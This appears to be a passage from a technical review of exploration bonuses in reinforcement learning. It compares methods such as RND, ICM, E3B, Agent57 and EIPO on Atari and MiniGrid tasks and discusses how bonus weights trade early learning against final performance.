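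*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus et al., 2021) extended the comparison to 60 games. Apart from the large gain on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonuses raised scores on a few games and lowered them by a similar amount on others. The gains were not concentrated in the hard games, so the bonuses were not trading worse scores on easy games for better scores on hard ones. Only Noisy Networks, which explores by adding random noise to the network's weights and uses no bonus, improved scores across the whole set.

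One explanation is that Rainbow had already solved much of the problem. Bellemare and colleagues called a game hard when DQN with ε-greedy could not reach a high score, but Rainbow often could. Rainbow replays surprising experiences more often than routine ones, so it can learn a lot from a single reward found by chance and has less need of a bonus to make such events common. Whether a task is hard to explore therefore depends partly on the learner.

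Taïga and colleagues also continued some runs to 1 billion frames, in case the bonuses needed more time. On the easy games, every method kept improving. On the hard ones, most scores levelled off or fell, and only RND on *Montezuma's Revenge* benefited from the extra training. The methods compared much as they had at 200 million frames, which is evidence against a large delayed benefit or harm from the bonuses.

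These results are for agents from 2019, and they may understate how well RND performs. The experimenters used its bonus without the other techniques from the original work, some of which had contributed a good deal to its score.

### RND against plain PPO

Chen and colleagues tested RND with PPO, the learner Burda and colleagues had designed it for, on 61 Atari games with at least five runs per game. They scored each run by its median task return over the last hundred episodes. The probability that a run with RND beat a run of plain PPO was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52).

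That interval rules out a consistent advantage for either agent across the games, but results on individual games differ widely. RND was far ahead on *Montezuma's Revenge* and PPO was far ahead on *James Bond*. On the games where RND did better, its mean score was about 385 on a scale where plain PPO scores 1, with an interval from 86 to 757. Because Chen and colleagues selected those games by their outcome, this mean doesn't estimate the effect on a typical game. It does show that a bonus can make a near-zero score hundreds of times larger, whereas on most games it can lose at most the score that PPO would have earned.

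To show how the losses can arise, they built a small map that gave a task reward of 1 for each step the agent spent at a spot near the top. Coloured objects appeared in new places in every episode in a corridor along the bottom, so the RND bonus there never faded. Over five runs, the agent with RND earned less task reward than plain PPO. Plain PPO was not ideal either. The experimenters suggest that it never found the goal in some runs, so some exploration was useful even on a map designed to make the bonus a distraction.

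### Small maps and visible behaviour

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues used MiniGrid, a collection of small puzzle maps, to study how bonuses affect an agent's behavior as well as its score. They trained PPO ten times on each of five maps with a count bonus, an entropy bonus, ICM or no bonus. The agent received the task reward only at the end of a successful attempt, and the reward was higher for faster attempts.

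DoorKey-8x8, where the agent must fetch a key to reach a goal behind a locked door, is close to the best case for a bonus. Agents with any of the three bonuses reached the top reward earlier than agents without one, and those with the count bonus were fastest. Two of ten runs failed both without a bonus and with the entropy bonus, while fewer failed with the count bonus or ICM. Successful runs ended at about the same reward with or without a bonus. On the 16-by-16 version, only agents with the count bonus learned the task, and they did so in four of ten runs.

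By contrast, all three bonuses lowered the average reward in FourRooms, where the agent and the goal start at random places in four connected rooms. The count bonus lowered it only slightly. The agents with bonuses also covered no more of the environment than the agent without one. Maps of where the agents spent their time show that those with ICM or the entropy bonus searched too long inside rooms instead of moving on.

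It's less clear that this loss would last. Rewards in FourRooms were still unstable at around 0.6 when training stopped, while agents in an earlier study had reached about 0.9. The paper gives three different training lengths, 2, 10 and 20.48 million frames, and its stated settings imply about 2 million. The earlier study used 40 million, and its count bonus reached the top reward in FourRooms sooner than any other method. So the loss may be due to slow learning or too large a bonus weight rather than a worse final policy.

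The bonuses also changed how the agents behaved. On DoorKey-8x8, agents with a count bonus still approached the key from several directions at the end of training, often by a route one square longer than necessary. In a puzzle where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, agents with an entropy bonus learned to go to the red door efficiently but appeared to ignore the blue one. The experimenters suggest that these agents learned to avoid the blue door because its result was uncertain, since opening it earns a reward only if the red door is already open.

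Other changes were improvements. In an empty room, the agent without a bonus sometimes took a path with unnecessary turns, while the agent with an entropy bonus nearly always took the best path. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that bonuses moved the final policy closer to the best one more often than they moved it further away, and that their side effects may be less harmful than other researchers have suggested. This conclusion fits their results on the door puzzles better than their results on FourRooms.

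They also tested GRM, which takes each bonus back later in the episode so that the best policy stays the same. The results were mixed:

- On DoorKey-8x8, GRM delayed the point at which agents reached the top reward.
- On the 16-by-16 version, it raised the count bonus from four successful runs to six.
- On the red and blue doors, the count bonus succeeded in all ten runs without GRM and in seven with it.
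- In FourRooms, GRM with an entropy bonus was the only combination that did not lower the average reward.

GRM did not reliably make agents behave more like the no-bonus agent either. In FourRooms, it reduced policy divergence from 0.84 to 0.67 with the entropy bonus but raised it from 0.62 to 0.72 with the count bonus.

### How the kind of bonus matters

The earlier MiniGrid study, *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025), recorded when each agent found the task reward for the first, second and third time. This separates finding a reward from learning to return to it. Each figure in the table is an average of five runs, in thousands of frames. In the first two tasks the agent received a symbolic description of nearby squares, and in the third it received an image.

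| Task | Reward found | No bonus | Count | Entropy | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-16x16, symbols | first time | 1,242 | 496 | 595 | 1,089 |
| DoorKey-16x16, symbols | third time | 3,187 | 783 | 3,301 | 1,684 |
| FourRooms, symbols | first time | 25 | 15 | 2,479 | 89 |
| FourRooms, symbols | third time | 150 | 52 | 6,875 | 275 |
| DoorKey-8x8, images | first time | 31 | 93 | 27 | 445 |
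| DoorKey-8x8, images | third time | 76 | 144 | 125 | 714 |

On the large DoorKey map, the entropy bonus halved the time to the first reward, but agents with it took slightly longer than agents with no bonus to find the reward a third time. An entropy bonus encourages varied actions wherever the agent is, so it can help the agent reach the reward by luck without drawing it back there. The count bonus cut the time to the first reward by a factor of 2.5 and the time to the third by a factor of about four, so it helped more with returning to the reward than with finding it.

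The averages hide a lot of variation between runs. In FourRooms, one slow run accounts for the apparent hundredfold delay in reaching the first reward with the entropy bonus. The five runs averaged 2.5 million frames with a standard deviation of about 5.5 million, so one run must have taken roughly 12 million frames, while in the other four the agent found the reward almost at once.

When the agent observed symbols, the count bonus led to the best final returns on every map, and the agent's choices quickly became less random as the bonus faded. With images, the advantage disappeared. Kayal and colleagues had to group similar images with a simple hashing scheme before counting them, and the groups did not reflect what mattered for the task. In the image version of DoorKey, the count bonus and ICM delayed even the first reward. The entropy bonus needs no description of the state, so images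 hurt its performance less, and it ended slightly ahead on two of the image maps.

They also tried DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning a set of behaviours that an observer could tell apart. The agents practised these behaviours for 25 million frames without task reward, then trained on the task for 15 million. The DIAYN agents ended with lower returns than agents trained on the task from the start, with both symbols and images. Behaviours that are easy to tell apart may not help with the task, and in the symbolic version of DoorKey the DIAYN agents never reached the goal.

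### What the task reward already teaches

Bonuses are designed for sparse rewards, and a dense reward can make them harmful. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) reports that ICM, RND and a third bonus can hinder learning in an environment with dense reward. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested whether reward density is the cause. They kept the environment, agent and bonus the same and changed only what the agent was rewarded for in the task.

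Their main environment, MysteryPath, contains an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same until the episode ends. The agent has to find the path by trial and error and remember the safe squares after each fall. The experimenters combined several kinds of memory network with E3B, with NovelD or with no bonus. They trained each combination ten times for 20 million steps and measured the share of attempts that reached the goal over the last fifth of training. There were four versions of the task reward:

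- **Sparse:** 1 for reaching the goal.
- **Penalty:** the same, minus 1/128 for each step off the path.
- **Distractor:** a small payment for re-entering squares the agent already knows, in addition to the reward for the goal.
- **Aligned:** 0.1 for each step of forward progress along the path the agent has already confirmed.

The table gives success rates for two of the memory networks. RetNet remembered the path well, but GRU, an older design, did not.

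| Memory network | Bonus | Sparse | Penalty | Distractor | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | none | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| RetNet | E3B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| RetNet | NovelD | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| GRU | none | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| GRU | E3B | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| GRU | NovelD | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The E3B bonus raised RetNet's success rate from 0.16 to 0.56 with the sparse reward, but the same bonus at the same weight lowered it from 0.75 to 0.61 with the aligned reward. The agent already learned to remember and retrace the path from the aligned reward, so exploration could add little. But it still earned a bonus for stepping on unfamiliar squares off the path, even though doing so sent it back to the start. These scores come from deterministic policies, so exploratory noise can't explain the loss. Under the aligned reward,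 E3B lowered success for four of the five memory networks and made almost no difference to the fifth, GatedDeltaNet.

Agents can still need a bonus when the reward is dense, as the distractor reward shows. Agents could receive it about as often as the aligned reward, but for something useless. Collecting it forever would yield at most about 0.16, compared with 1 for reaching the goal, so the best policy was unchanged. But agents without a bonus almost stopped reaching the goal. Adding E3B brought RetNet back to 0.55, nearly the same as with the sparse reward.

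The penalty had an even stronger effect. A perfect agent never leaves the path and so never incurs it, but a learner has to leave the path to find out where it is. Without a bonus, every memory network learned to stay until time ran out on squares it had found to be safe, and none reached the goal even once in 20 million steps. Agents with a bonus reached the goal within 10,000 steps in the runs with a reported time of first success.

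E3B's average bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty and NovelD's was 0.3 times, yet both got the agents out of the stalemate. Malegaonkar and colleagues infer that a bonus can do this without outweighing the penalty. That may be right, but NovelD gives a bonus only on the first visit to a square, so its average could include some bonuses larger than the penalty at the moments when an agent tries something new.

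This difference in timing also explains why NovelD did less harm than E3B under the aligned reward. E3B adds a bonus at every step, which competes with a task reward that is also informative at every step, while NovelD adds none at most steps. NovelD made no clear difference to RetNet, lowered GRU a little and raised GatedDeltaNet from 0.67 to 0.82.

The E3B bonus made the agents almost insensitive to the design of the task reward. Across the different task rewards, RetNet's success rate with E3B stayed between 0.55 and 0.61, and GRU's at 0.17 or 0.18. The bonus therefore helps a lot when the task reward misleads the agent, but it hurts performance when the task reward encourages the right behavior.

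A bonus also can't replace memory. Under the sparse reward, an agent with no memory succeeded in 6% of attempts without a bonus. With E3B it almost never succeeded, because it visited more squares but could not remember what it learned.

The same bonuses had different effects in two other environments. In one, the agent had to look at an object near the start and choose the matching object at a distant junction. Without a bonus, GRU, RetNet and a third network, LSTM, guessed at the junction and were right half the time. With E3B, all three were right in more than 90% of attempts, because the agents went to look at the object and each network could easily remember it. In the other environment, the agent saw ten symbols in a fixed order and had to repeat them backwards. Its actions could not change what it saw, and no bonus had a substantial effect.

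### Three patterns

In these experiments, a bonus can fall short of a plain gain in three ways: the agent learns faster but ends at the same level, learns faster but ends at a lower level, or does worse throughout. Taïga and colleagues' published scores at 10 and 50 million frames include an example of each, plus a case that reverses the usual trade-off. In all four games, the comparison is between ε-greedy and pseudo-counts.

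| Game | ε-greedy, 10 million | Pseudo-counts, 10 million | ε-greedy, 50 million | Pseudo-counts, 50 million | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Road Runner* | 33,743 | 39,146 | 50,560 | 50,916 | Faster, same level later |
| *Time Pilot* | 2,970 | 4,516 | 8,902 | 4,786 | Faster, worse later |
| *Up'n Down* | 14,238 | 4,374 | 15,097 | 9,151 | Worse at both points |
| *Seaquest* | 1,712 | 1,476 | 4,916 | 19,228 | Slower, better later |

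**A bonus can speed up learning without changing final performance.** DoorKey-8x8 is the best example outside Atari. With the count bonus, the agent reached the top reward sooner, and that reward was no lower than without the bonus. Theory predicts this for a bonus that fades, on a task the agent could probably have learned anyway. The lasting benefit is that fewer runs fail.

A bonus can speed up early learning but worsen final performance, and most of the theoretical argument concerns this trade-off. In *Time Pilot*, for example, the agent with pseudo-counts was 52% ahead at 10 million frames but 46% behind at 50 million, having barely improved in between.

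Across all 60 games, pseudo-counts went from ahead of ε-greedy to behind it in 7 and from behind to ahead in 11. RND went from ahead to behind in 14 games and from behind to ahead in 13. If a coin toss decided the leader at each point, the expected number would be 15 in each direction, so the RND figures look like chance. Most of the differences are also small. Excluding games with negative scores, a lead of at least 10% became a deficit of at least 10% in only two games, *Time Pilot* with pseudo-counts and *Wizard of Wor* with RND.

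These counts show that clear crossings exist, but not that they are typical. Training continued to 200 million frames, and the counts would miss any crossing after 50 million. Two snapshots would also miss a lead that came and went before 10 million frames.

On some tasks, an agent with a bonus does worse throughout training. Pseudo-counts were behind ε-greedy at both points in 34 of the 60 games. RND was behind at both points in 12 and ahead at both in 20. In the losing cases, the agent scored lower without learning faster, at least at the points measured. Noise in the bonus, a poor description of the state or an easily found task reward could each produce this result. FourRooms also fits this pattern at the training length that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues used.

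Some results can't show whether a bonus speeds up learning but lowers final performance. The drop from 0.75 to 0.61 with E3B is good evidence of lower final performance, but these scores are averages over the last fifth of training, so they don't show whether the agents with the bonus were ahead earlier. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent without a bonus never gets far enough to reveal a trade-off.

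### The effect of tuning on one game

A bonus can seem wrong for a task when only its weight is wrong. When Chen and colleagues searched for a better λ on a handful of games, a bonus about as large as the task reward substantially improved RND on *James Bond*, where it had lost heavily with the shared λ, but made it worse on *Yars' Revenge*. No single value gave consistent improvements, and the best value was hard to guess. *James Bond* counts as easy to explore, yet agents with a large bonus outperformed agents with a small one.

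Most researchers had tuned their bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which could favour weights too large for easier games. Taïga and colleagues checked this by retuning pseudo-counts and RND on *Pong*, *Asterix*, *Seaquest*, *Q\*bert* and *Breakout*. The best weight for pseudo-counts fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001. Scores rose on these five games, and the advantage over ε-greedy on *Seaquest* grew from 120% to 140%, but the bonuses did no better on other easy games.

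This is decent evidence that tuning on *Montezuma's Revenge* was not the main problem, but the check was limited. For RND, the new search gave the same weight as the old search, so it could hardly change the result. For both methods, the chosen weight was the smallest one tested, so a smaller one might have done less harm.

The same concern applies to the results on reward structure. Malegaonkar and colleagues chose λ = 0.03 by testing E3B on MysteryPath with the sparse reward, where exploration helps most, and then used that value everywhere. The drop under the aligned reward therefore shows the effect of improving the task reward while keeping the old bonus weight, and other useful weights might not cause one. Even with the sparse reward, the results were sensitive to the weight. With λ = 0.1, both networks they tried had a success rate of zero after 5 million steps, compared with about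 0.22 at λ = 0.03, although they ran the larger weight only once per network.

Tuning on each map separately doesn't guarantee comparable results either. In FourRooms, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues gave their count bonus a weight of 1, while Kayal and colleagues used 0.005. The two programs may scale the bonus differently, but a 200-fold difference in weight could easily contribute to the opposite results on that map.

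### Predicting the result

Reward sparsity alone is not enough to predict whether a bonus will help. The Atari games with sparse rewards mostly gained nothing from a bonus when the learner was Rainbow. The three environments of Malegaonkar and colleagues all had a version that gave reward only at the end, yet they responded in three different ways. A bonus's effect on the same game can also differ between learners. RND scored far below plain PPO on *James Bond*, but with Rainbow it scored slightly above ε-greedy at 50 million frames, 633 to 601.

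An agent's performance without a bonus is also not enough to predict whether a bonus will help. Under the aligned reward, GRU succeeded in only 31% of attempts without a bonus and did worse with E3B. At the distant junction, GatedDeltaNet was right 76% of the time without a bonus, and E3B raised that to 97%.

Malegaonkar and colleagues ask two questions about what the task reward trains an agent to do. The first is whether a simple machine could give the correct rewards without tracking what the agent has to remember. In MysteryPath it could, because it only has to check whether the agent has reached the goal, so the reward never directly trains the agent to remember the path. The second is whether the immediate reward favours the right action at each step. At the junction it does not, because going to look at the object earns no immediate reward.

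If the reward passes both tests, an agent with the right memory can provably act optimally by maximising its immediate reward, so it has nothing to gain from exploring. This explains why no bonus helped with the ten symbols. The proof doesn't predict how much a bonus will help when the reward fails a test. To apply the tests, a designer must also know what a successful agent has to remember, which is feasible for a small puzzle but much harder for a task nobody has solved.

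## Whether adjusting the bonus during training removes the trade-off

A designer who can't predict whether a task needs a bonus could let the bonus weight λ change as the agent learns. Ideally, the agent would explore heavily until it finds the task reward and then ignore the bonus. The weight can follow a fixed schedule, differ between several policies trained together, or depend on the task reward the agent earns. These methods reduce the loss in final performance on many tasks, but none removes the trade-off. With a fixed schedule, the designer has to guess when to reduce the bonus. Adjusting the weight based on task reward avoids that guess, but there is little information to base the adjustment on until the agent finds some reward.

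### Fixed schedules

The simplest approach is to lower λ on a timetable. Chen and colleagues tested a version called Decay-RND, in which the weight falls in a straight line over the first I rounds of training and then stays at its minimum:

$$\lambda(i) = \lambda_{\max} - \frac{i}{I}\,(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}).$$

Once the weight on the bonus reaches zero, the best policy for the mixed reward is also the best policy for the task. But the agent may not have found a good policy by then.

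A fixed schedule for reducing the bonus assumes that the designer knows roughly how long exploration will take. Suppose an agent with a full bonus has the same small chance of finding its first reward on every frame, and takes 20 million frames on average to find it. If the bonus ends after 50 million frames, about 8% of runs will not have found a reward by then. If the average is 50 million frames, the figure is 37%. The true figures would be higher because the bonus weakens before it ends. If the average is only a million frames, the agent trains for most of the 50 million frames with a bonus it no longer needs.

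An agent that finds the reward before the bonus ends may still perform worse as the bonus decays. With the decay schedule PIES, scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* fell along with the bonus. Decay doesn't always cause such a fall, since Decay-RND averaged 2,217 points on the same game, close to the 2,280 of RND with a constant bonus weight.

A change in λ also takes time to affect behaviour if the agent has learned a single value estimate from the mixed reward, because that estimate still includes bonuses at the old weight. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, avoid this by learning two estimates, Q for future task reward and U for future bonus. The agent takes the action with the highest

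$$Q(s,a) + \kappa\,U(s,a),$$

where κ plays the part of λ. Suppose two actions have task values of 1.0 and 0.9 and exploration values of 1 and 3. With κ = 0.1 the totals are 1.1 and 1.2, so the agent explores. If the designer sets κ to 0, it switches to the first action immediately. The designer still has to decide when to do that.

### Many weights at once

A designer can also train policies with different bonus weights side by side, rather than choosing when to lower a single weight. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent with 32 policies in one network, with weights from 0 to 0.3. The policy with a weight of 0 performs the task. The bonus rewards states unlike those already visited in the current episode, and is multiplied by an RND factor between 1 and 5. Since the factor never drops below 1, the bonus never disappears, and the agent can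 keep returning to familiar places that lead somewhere new.

The table compares this agent with a single-policy version, which uses a bonus weight of 0.3, and with R2D2, the agent on which both are based. In this comparison, R2D2 is trained with the same loss function but no bonus. Each score is an average of three runs of 35 billion frames.

| Game | No bonus | One policy with bonus | 32 policies |
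|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,300 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| *Private Eye* | 32,500 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
| *Pong* | 20.9 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| *Breakout* | 838 | 864 | 533 |
| *Beam Rider* | 111,100 | 114,600 | 68,700 |

The benefit is clearest in *Pong*, where an agent with a single exploring policy lost badly, while the agent with 32 policies had one that ignored the bonus and played almost perfectly. But in *Breakout* and *Beam Rider*, the agent with 32 policies did worse than either alternative. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that learning about the bonus interferes with the policy that ignores it, because all the policies share one network.

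The "random coin" test in *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) supports this explanation. An agent starts in a room of 15 by 15 squares that is empty except for one coin. Picking up the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The best task policy goes straight to the coin, while the best exploring policy avoids it and visits every other square. When one network estimated both task reward and bonus, the task policy failed to get the coin more often as the largest bonus weight increased. Using a separate network for each made the task policy much more robust.

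Their agent, Agent57, has these separate networks and also changes how often it uses each policy. The earlier agent used all 32 policies equally often. Agent57 chooses among them with a bandit algorithm that aims to maximize the task score per episode. Because the policies keep improving, the algorithm is a version of sliding-window UCB that considers only the last 160 episodes. While every policy scores zero, the bandit does not favor any of them, so the strongly exploring policies are still used, which is an advantage over a single weight that adjusts itself.

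Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It passed the benchmark on 51 of them within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for the last one, *Skiing*. A trade-off between games remained, because Agent57 did better on the hardest games but worse on a typical one than a version of R2D2 without a bonus. That version used a similar bandit to choose only the discount factor, and it beat the benchmark on 54 games. Its median score was 2,357, compared with 1,933 for Agent57, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human benchmark is 100.

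The bandit's choices suggest that no single schedule suits every game. On *Gravitar*, *James Bond* and two other games, exploratory policies scored best early in training and task-focused ones later. On *Hero*, a large bonus weight was generally best throughout. But each large weight came with a low discount factor, so the result on *Hero* may be due more to the discount than to exploration.

Training many policies need not take as much experience as Agent57 used. Its successor MEME, described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), averaged 41,049 points on *Alien* after 200 million frames. Agent57 had 3,094 after 1 billion frames and reached 252,890 after 90 billion.

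### Learning the intrinsic reward

If the best reward for training a limited agent can differ from the task reward, as Singh and colleagues argued, the agent might learn that reward as it goes along. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, use a network with parameters η to compute the intrinsic reward, and update it together with the policy, whose parameters are θ:

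$$\theta' = \theta + a\,\nabla_\theta J_{E+I}(\theta), \qquad \eta' = \eta + b\,\nabla_{\theta'} J_E(\theta')\,\nabla_\eta \theta'.$$

Here a and b are step sizes and $J_{E+I}$ is the return on the mixed reward, which combines the task and intrinsic rewards. The first update changes the policy to increase this return. The second computes how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have changed the new policy, then adjusts the intrinsic reward in the direction that would have increased the return on the task reward alone.

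The experimenters added this method to A2C on 15 Atari games where A2C already performed well but could still improve. The learned reward raised scores on most of the games, but the experimenters still had to choose λ. They tried six values of λ, along with four values of another setting, and plotted the best results. Plain A2C kept its standard settings, so some of the improvement may come from this search.

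The second update also has two limitations for exploration. It is based only on the effect of the next policy update, so it gives no credit to exploration that increases task return only much later. And if an episode contains no task reward, the estimated gradient of task return is zero, so the episode doesn't change the intrinsic reward.

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) addresses the first limit by training the intrinsic reward over whole lifetimes of many episodes. In small experiments, the learned rewards encouraged the agent both to explore and to use what it had found, and something like curiosity emerged in the sets of tasks where it was useful. The rewards also worked for agents with different actions or learning algorithms. But training them requires a supply of related tasks. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) combines a learned intrinsic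 reward with an ordinary count bonus, which can keep the agent exploring while the learned part has little to learn from.

A newer method learns only the bonus's weight, but sets it separately for each state. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to choose weights between 0.1 and 2 for the ICM bonus. The network is trained to make the weighted bonus correlate with the task return that follows, so states where surprises tend to precede success get a larger weight.

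They compared the learned weight with five fixed weights and with no bonus on five MiniGrid maps, using five runs each. On four maps, agents with the learned weight learned faster early on and varied less between runs. They describe the gain as faster, more stable learning, not higher peak asymptotic performance. On two of the door puzzles, the learned weight fell towards its minimum of 0.1 as the agent improved.

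On the fifth map, a large empty room, the learned weight gave no clear advantage. Almost every return was zero until the agent reached the goal, so the bonus had nothing to correlate with and the weights stayed near their starting value. Correlation can also be misleading once the agent finds reward, because a surprise next to the goal precedes a high return whether or not exploring there was useful. The method may therefore increase the bonus near the goal, where the agent needs it least.

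### EIPO's constraint on task reward

Chen and colleagues start from a limit on how much harm the bonus may do. Their method, EIPO (extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation), looks for the policy with the highest mixed return among those that earn as much task reward as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi').$$

An exact solution would have no trade-off, because the bonus could only break ties between policies that are equally good at the task. But nobody knows the best task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it as a stand-in for the best policy.

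A standard technique, the Lagrangian, turns the constraint into an adjustable penalty with a multiplier α:

$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J_{E+I}(\pi) + \alpha\Big(J_E(\pi) - \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')\Big).$$

For a given α, the mixed policy in effect maximises $(1+\alpha)\,r_E + \lambda r_I$, so the bonus has a weight of λ/(1+α) relative to the task reward. This weight falls from λ when α is 0 to λ/2 when α is 1 and λ/10 when α is 9, but it never reaches zero.

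Training alternates between two stages:

1. The mixed policy acts, and the task-only policy trains on the resulting data. This lets the task-only policy catch up with anything useful that exploration has found.
2. The task-only policy acts, and the mixed policy trains on that data, trying to do better than the task-only policy on the combined objective.

EIPO changes stage when the current one stops making progress, since switching at every update gave each policy too little training. After each second stage it also updates the multiplier:

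$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\,\big[J_E(\pi_{\text{mixed}}) - J_E(\pi_{\text{task}})\big],$$

with β a small step size. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises and the bonus counts for less. If it earns more, α falls and the bonus counts for more. With the true best policy as the reference, α could never fall, because no policy earns more than the best. It can fall in practice because exploration may put the mixed policy ahead of an imperfect stand-in.

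The comparison between the policies is also approximate. To avoid collecting separate data for each, EIPO estimates one policy's return from the other's experience, which works only if the two behave similarly.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on their corridor map, where novel objects distracted the RND agent from its goal. Over five runs, EIPO earned more task reward than RND or plain PPO. During roughly the first half million steps, α fell, which gave the bonus more weight. Between half a million and a million steps, the agent found the goal and α levelled off. After that, both α and the agent's task return rose.

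The early fall in α is a little puzzling. If neither policy earns any extrinsic reward, their returns are equal and α should not change. Perhaps the mixed policy was already reaching the goal occasionally, or the estimated difference was inaccurate. In a task where the first reward takes much longer to find, EIPO may have no basis for moving the weight from its starting value.

### EIPO on Atari

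On 61 Atari games, a run of EIPO with an RND bonus beat a run of task-only PPO with probability 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67), while plain RND did so with probability 0.49. EIPO beat Decay-RND with probability 0.59 and was also ahead of every other method in the comparison. These included Decoupled-RND, which is based on the two-policy method of Schäfer and colleagues. Decoupled-RND keeps the two policies similar but has no constraint on task reward. It did no better against PPO than an ordinary mixed reward, so the similarity between the policies doesn't explain EIPO's advantage.

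The probabilities are good evidence that EIPO makes a bonus safer to use on an unfamiliar game. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from adjusting α, because EIPO also rescales the task reward by its running variation. The next table includes RND with the same rescaling and a constant bonus weight.

| Game | PPO | RND | RND, rescaled | Decay-RND | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
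| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| *Yars' Revenge* | 92,556 | 73,411 | 85,852 | 77,850 | 149,710 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |
| *Double Dunk* | −1.3 | 18.0 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.9 |

On *James Bond*, the best-known case of harm from RND, rescaling alone reversed the whole loss. *Star Gunner* and *Yars' Revenge* are better evidence for EIPO, which scored far higher there than PPO and the other RND versions in the table. But Decoupled-RND also scored well on both games, so training two policies on shared data may explain part of the gain. On *Gopher* and *Double Dunk*, EIPO lost the large advantage that plain RND had over PPO. The rescaled version lost it too, so rescaling may be the cause, although Decay-RND kept most of the gain on *Gopher*.

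A method might protect the agent on easy games by giving up exploration on hard ones. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked separately at the 30 games where RND had beaten PPO, scaling the scores so that PPO's was 1.

| Method | Mean | 95% interval for the mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 384.57 | 85.57 to 756.69 | 1.22 |
| RND, rescaled | 427.08 | 86.53 to 851.52 | 1.05 |
| Decay-RND | 383.83 | 84.19 to 753.17 | 1.04 |
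| Decoupled-RND | 1.54 | 1.09 to 2.12 | 1.00 |
| EIPO | 435.56 | 109.45 to 874.88 | 1.13 |

EIPO has the highest mean, but the intervals are very wide, and nearly all of each large mean comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*. RND's 2,280 points on that game are about 11,400 times PPO's 0.2, which adds about 380 to RND's mean over 30 games. Decoupled-RND scored zero on it, which explains almost all of the gap between its mean of 1.54 and the other means.

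The medians better represent a typical game. By this measure, RND scored 22% above PPO and EIPO 13% above, so EIPO kept a little over half of the benefit. The comparison favours RND somewhat, because some of the wins that put these games on the list were probably due to chance. Even so, the medians don't support the idea that EIPO keeps the full benefit of a bonus.

In most games α rose during training, which reduced the bonus's weight as a decay schedule would. In some it fell, giving the bonus more weight towards the end. On *Carnival*, the score jumped when α fell late in training, and EIPO finished at 5,534 compared with 4,791 for Decay-RND. A fixed decay schedule would have prevented this late increase in the bonus's weight, though the timing doesn't prove that the increase caused the jump.

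Chen and colleagues also tested EIPO with ICM on six games, without retuning the starting value or step size of α, and found less consistent gains. In *Kaboom*, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so ICM gives a high bonus for dying. EIPO reduced the resulting loss in performance but did not eliminate it. EIPO performed poorly in *Enduro*, which the researchers attribute to its being unable to switch the bonus off completely. On simulated movement tasks with dense rewards, PPO, RND and EIPO finished at about the same level, so there was no loss for EIPO to prevent.

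### When the task-only policy is a poor reference

The task-only policy is a useful reference only if it can learn the task. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) tested EIPO on 29 simulated robot tasks where the task-only policy often can't. The extra reward in these tasks is a set of hand-designed hints about how to move rather than an exploration bonus, but it still has to be balanced against the task reward. EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone, but no better than training on the hints alone. This is because EIPO's constraint is to match the task-only policy, which is easy when that policy is weak.

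HEPO, Lee and colleagues' method, requires the main policy to earn at least as much task reward as a policy trained only on the hints. Each policy collects half the data in every round, instead of the two taking turns. HEPO beat training on the hints alone with probability 0.62. In tests on a few of the tasks, going back to a reference policy trained only on the task reward made performance notably worse, sometimes worse than using only the hints. Going back to taking turns made performance drop in the middle of training. Lee and colleagues suggest that when one policy collects all the data for a while, the data become too unlike the other policy's behaviour for it to learn from.

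HEPO also helped when the hints were badly designed. Twelve graduate students each wrote an extra reward for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet, and two of them accidentally rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO did significantly better than training on the students' rewards alone in 9 of the 12 cases. Its interquartile mean was 0.94, compared with 0.44 for the students' rewards alone, on a scale where 1 is the result of training on the benchmark's own carefully engineered hints.

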